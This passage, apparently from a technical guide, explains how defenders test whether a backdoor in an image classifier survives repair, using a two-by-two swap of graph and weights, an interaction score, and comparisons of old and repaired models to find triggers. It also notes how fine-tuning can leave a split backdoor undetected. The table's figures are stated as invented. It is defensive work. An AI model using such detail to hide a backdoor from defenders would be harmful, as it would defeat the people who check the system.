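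A defender who knows the trigger can test for traces of the backdoor by training a copy of the repaired model and a copy of a clean one on the same small set of poisoned examples, then discarding both copies. If the repaired model learns the trigger much faster, traces of the backdoor remain. The set has to be small because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. The same test could expose a supporting hybrid in which the architecture makes a network learn triggers unusually quickly. The defender would then compare two freshly trained networks, one with the suspect architecture and one with an ordinary design.

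### A two-by-two test

A defender who knows the trigger can find out how the two parts work together by testing four versions of the model, pairing either the supplied or the trusted graph with either the supplied or the retrained weights. One retraining run is enough if the branch has no trainable weights of its own, because the new weights should then also fit the supplied graph.

The table gives invented attack success rates for four kinds of backdoor. An independently trained clean model gives the attacker's label to 2% of the same triggered images by mistake, so we shouldn't expect a repair to lower the rate below 2%.

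| Graph | Weights | Redundant hybrid | Split hybrid | Architectural part only | Learned part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Supplied | 99% | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Trusted | Supplied | 95% | 3% | 2% | 96% |
| Supplied | Retrained | 99% | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| Trusted | Retrained | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The redundant and split hybrids differ in the two middle rows, where the defender has replaced only one part. A single number can summarise the pattern:

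$$I = A_{GW} - A_G - A_W + A_0$$

Here $A_{GW}$ is the attack success rate with the supplied graph and weights, $A_G$ the rate with only the supplied graph, $A_W$ the rate with only the supplied weights, and $A_0$ the rate with neither. For the redundant hybrid, $I = 99 - 99 - 95 + 2 = -93$. For the split hybrid, $I = 97 - 2 - 3 + 2 = 94$. For both simpler backdoors, $I$ is 0. A supporting hybrid would usually have a smaller positive $I$ than the split hybrid, because one part works alone but less well than the two together.

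The clean model's error rate matters because some triggers confuse any network. In Yu's experiments, networks retrained on clean data gave the attacker's label to 0.7% of images with the patch and 7.0% of warped images. An attack success rate of 7% would therefore mean that the repair was complete for the warping trigger but had failed for the patch. Small differences can also be due to chance. With 1,000 test images, the gap between 3% and 2% in the table is only ten images.

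Fine-tuning instead of retraining could give the wrong diagnosis. In the tests of *HAMLOCK*, fine-tuning left the signal in the weights almost intact. If the same happened in a split hybrid, attack success would stay near 97% with the supplied graph and fine-tuned weights, and drop to 3% with the trusted graph and supplied weights. A purely architectural backdoor would produce the same pattern, so the defender would conclude that the weights were harmless. The backdoor could then return if a later update restored the branch.

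The defender also has to run the test separately for each known trigger. In the weld inspector, testing only the checkerboard would show the pattern for an architectural backdoor, and testing only the chalk mark would show the pattern for a learned one, so the defender needs both results to detect both parts.

A useful report gives clean accuracy, accuracy on the attacker's class, and the share of triggered images that get the correct label, as well as attack success. In one of Yu's control tests, for example, InstantForget replaced the features of every image, and attack success fell to zero because clean accuracy had collapsed to 9.8%.

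### When the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and so can't run the two-by-two test. Trying a list of likely triggers helps, but if none of them works, the defender has ruled out only the triggers on that list.

The defender can still rule out the old backdoor by checking where each part of the new model came from. If the graph comes from an independent trusted source, the weights started from new random numbers, the training data are clean and the export tools are genuine, then no part of the old backdoor can have survived, whatever its trigger was. The argument depends on all four assumptions, and the least certain will often be that the data are clean. If the defender repaired the old weights instead of replacing them, the argument doesn't apply, and the defender can report at most that no known trigger works.

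The old model can also help to find the trigger. The weld company can run the old and repaired models on every photograph the factory has saved, using an isolated computer, and look at the photographs they label differently. Suppose there are 100,000 photographs, and the old model labels 300 welds "sound" that the repaired model labels "faulty". Most of these may be ordinary disagreements, but a person can look through them in an afternoon. If 40 of them show the same mark, that mark is a likely trigger, and the company can put it through the two-by-two test.
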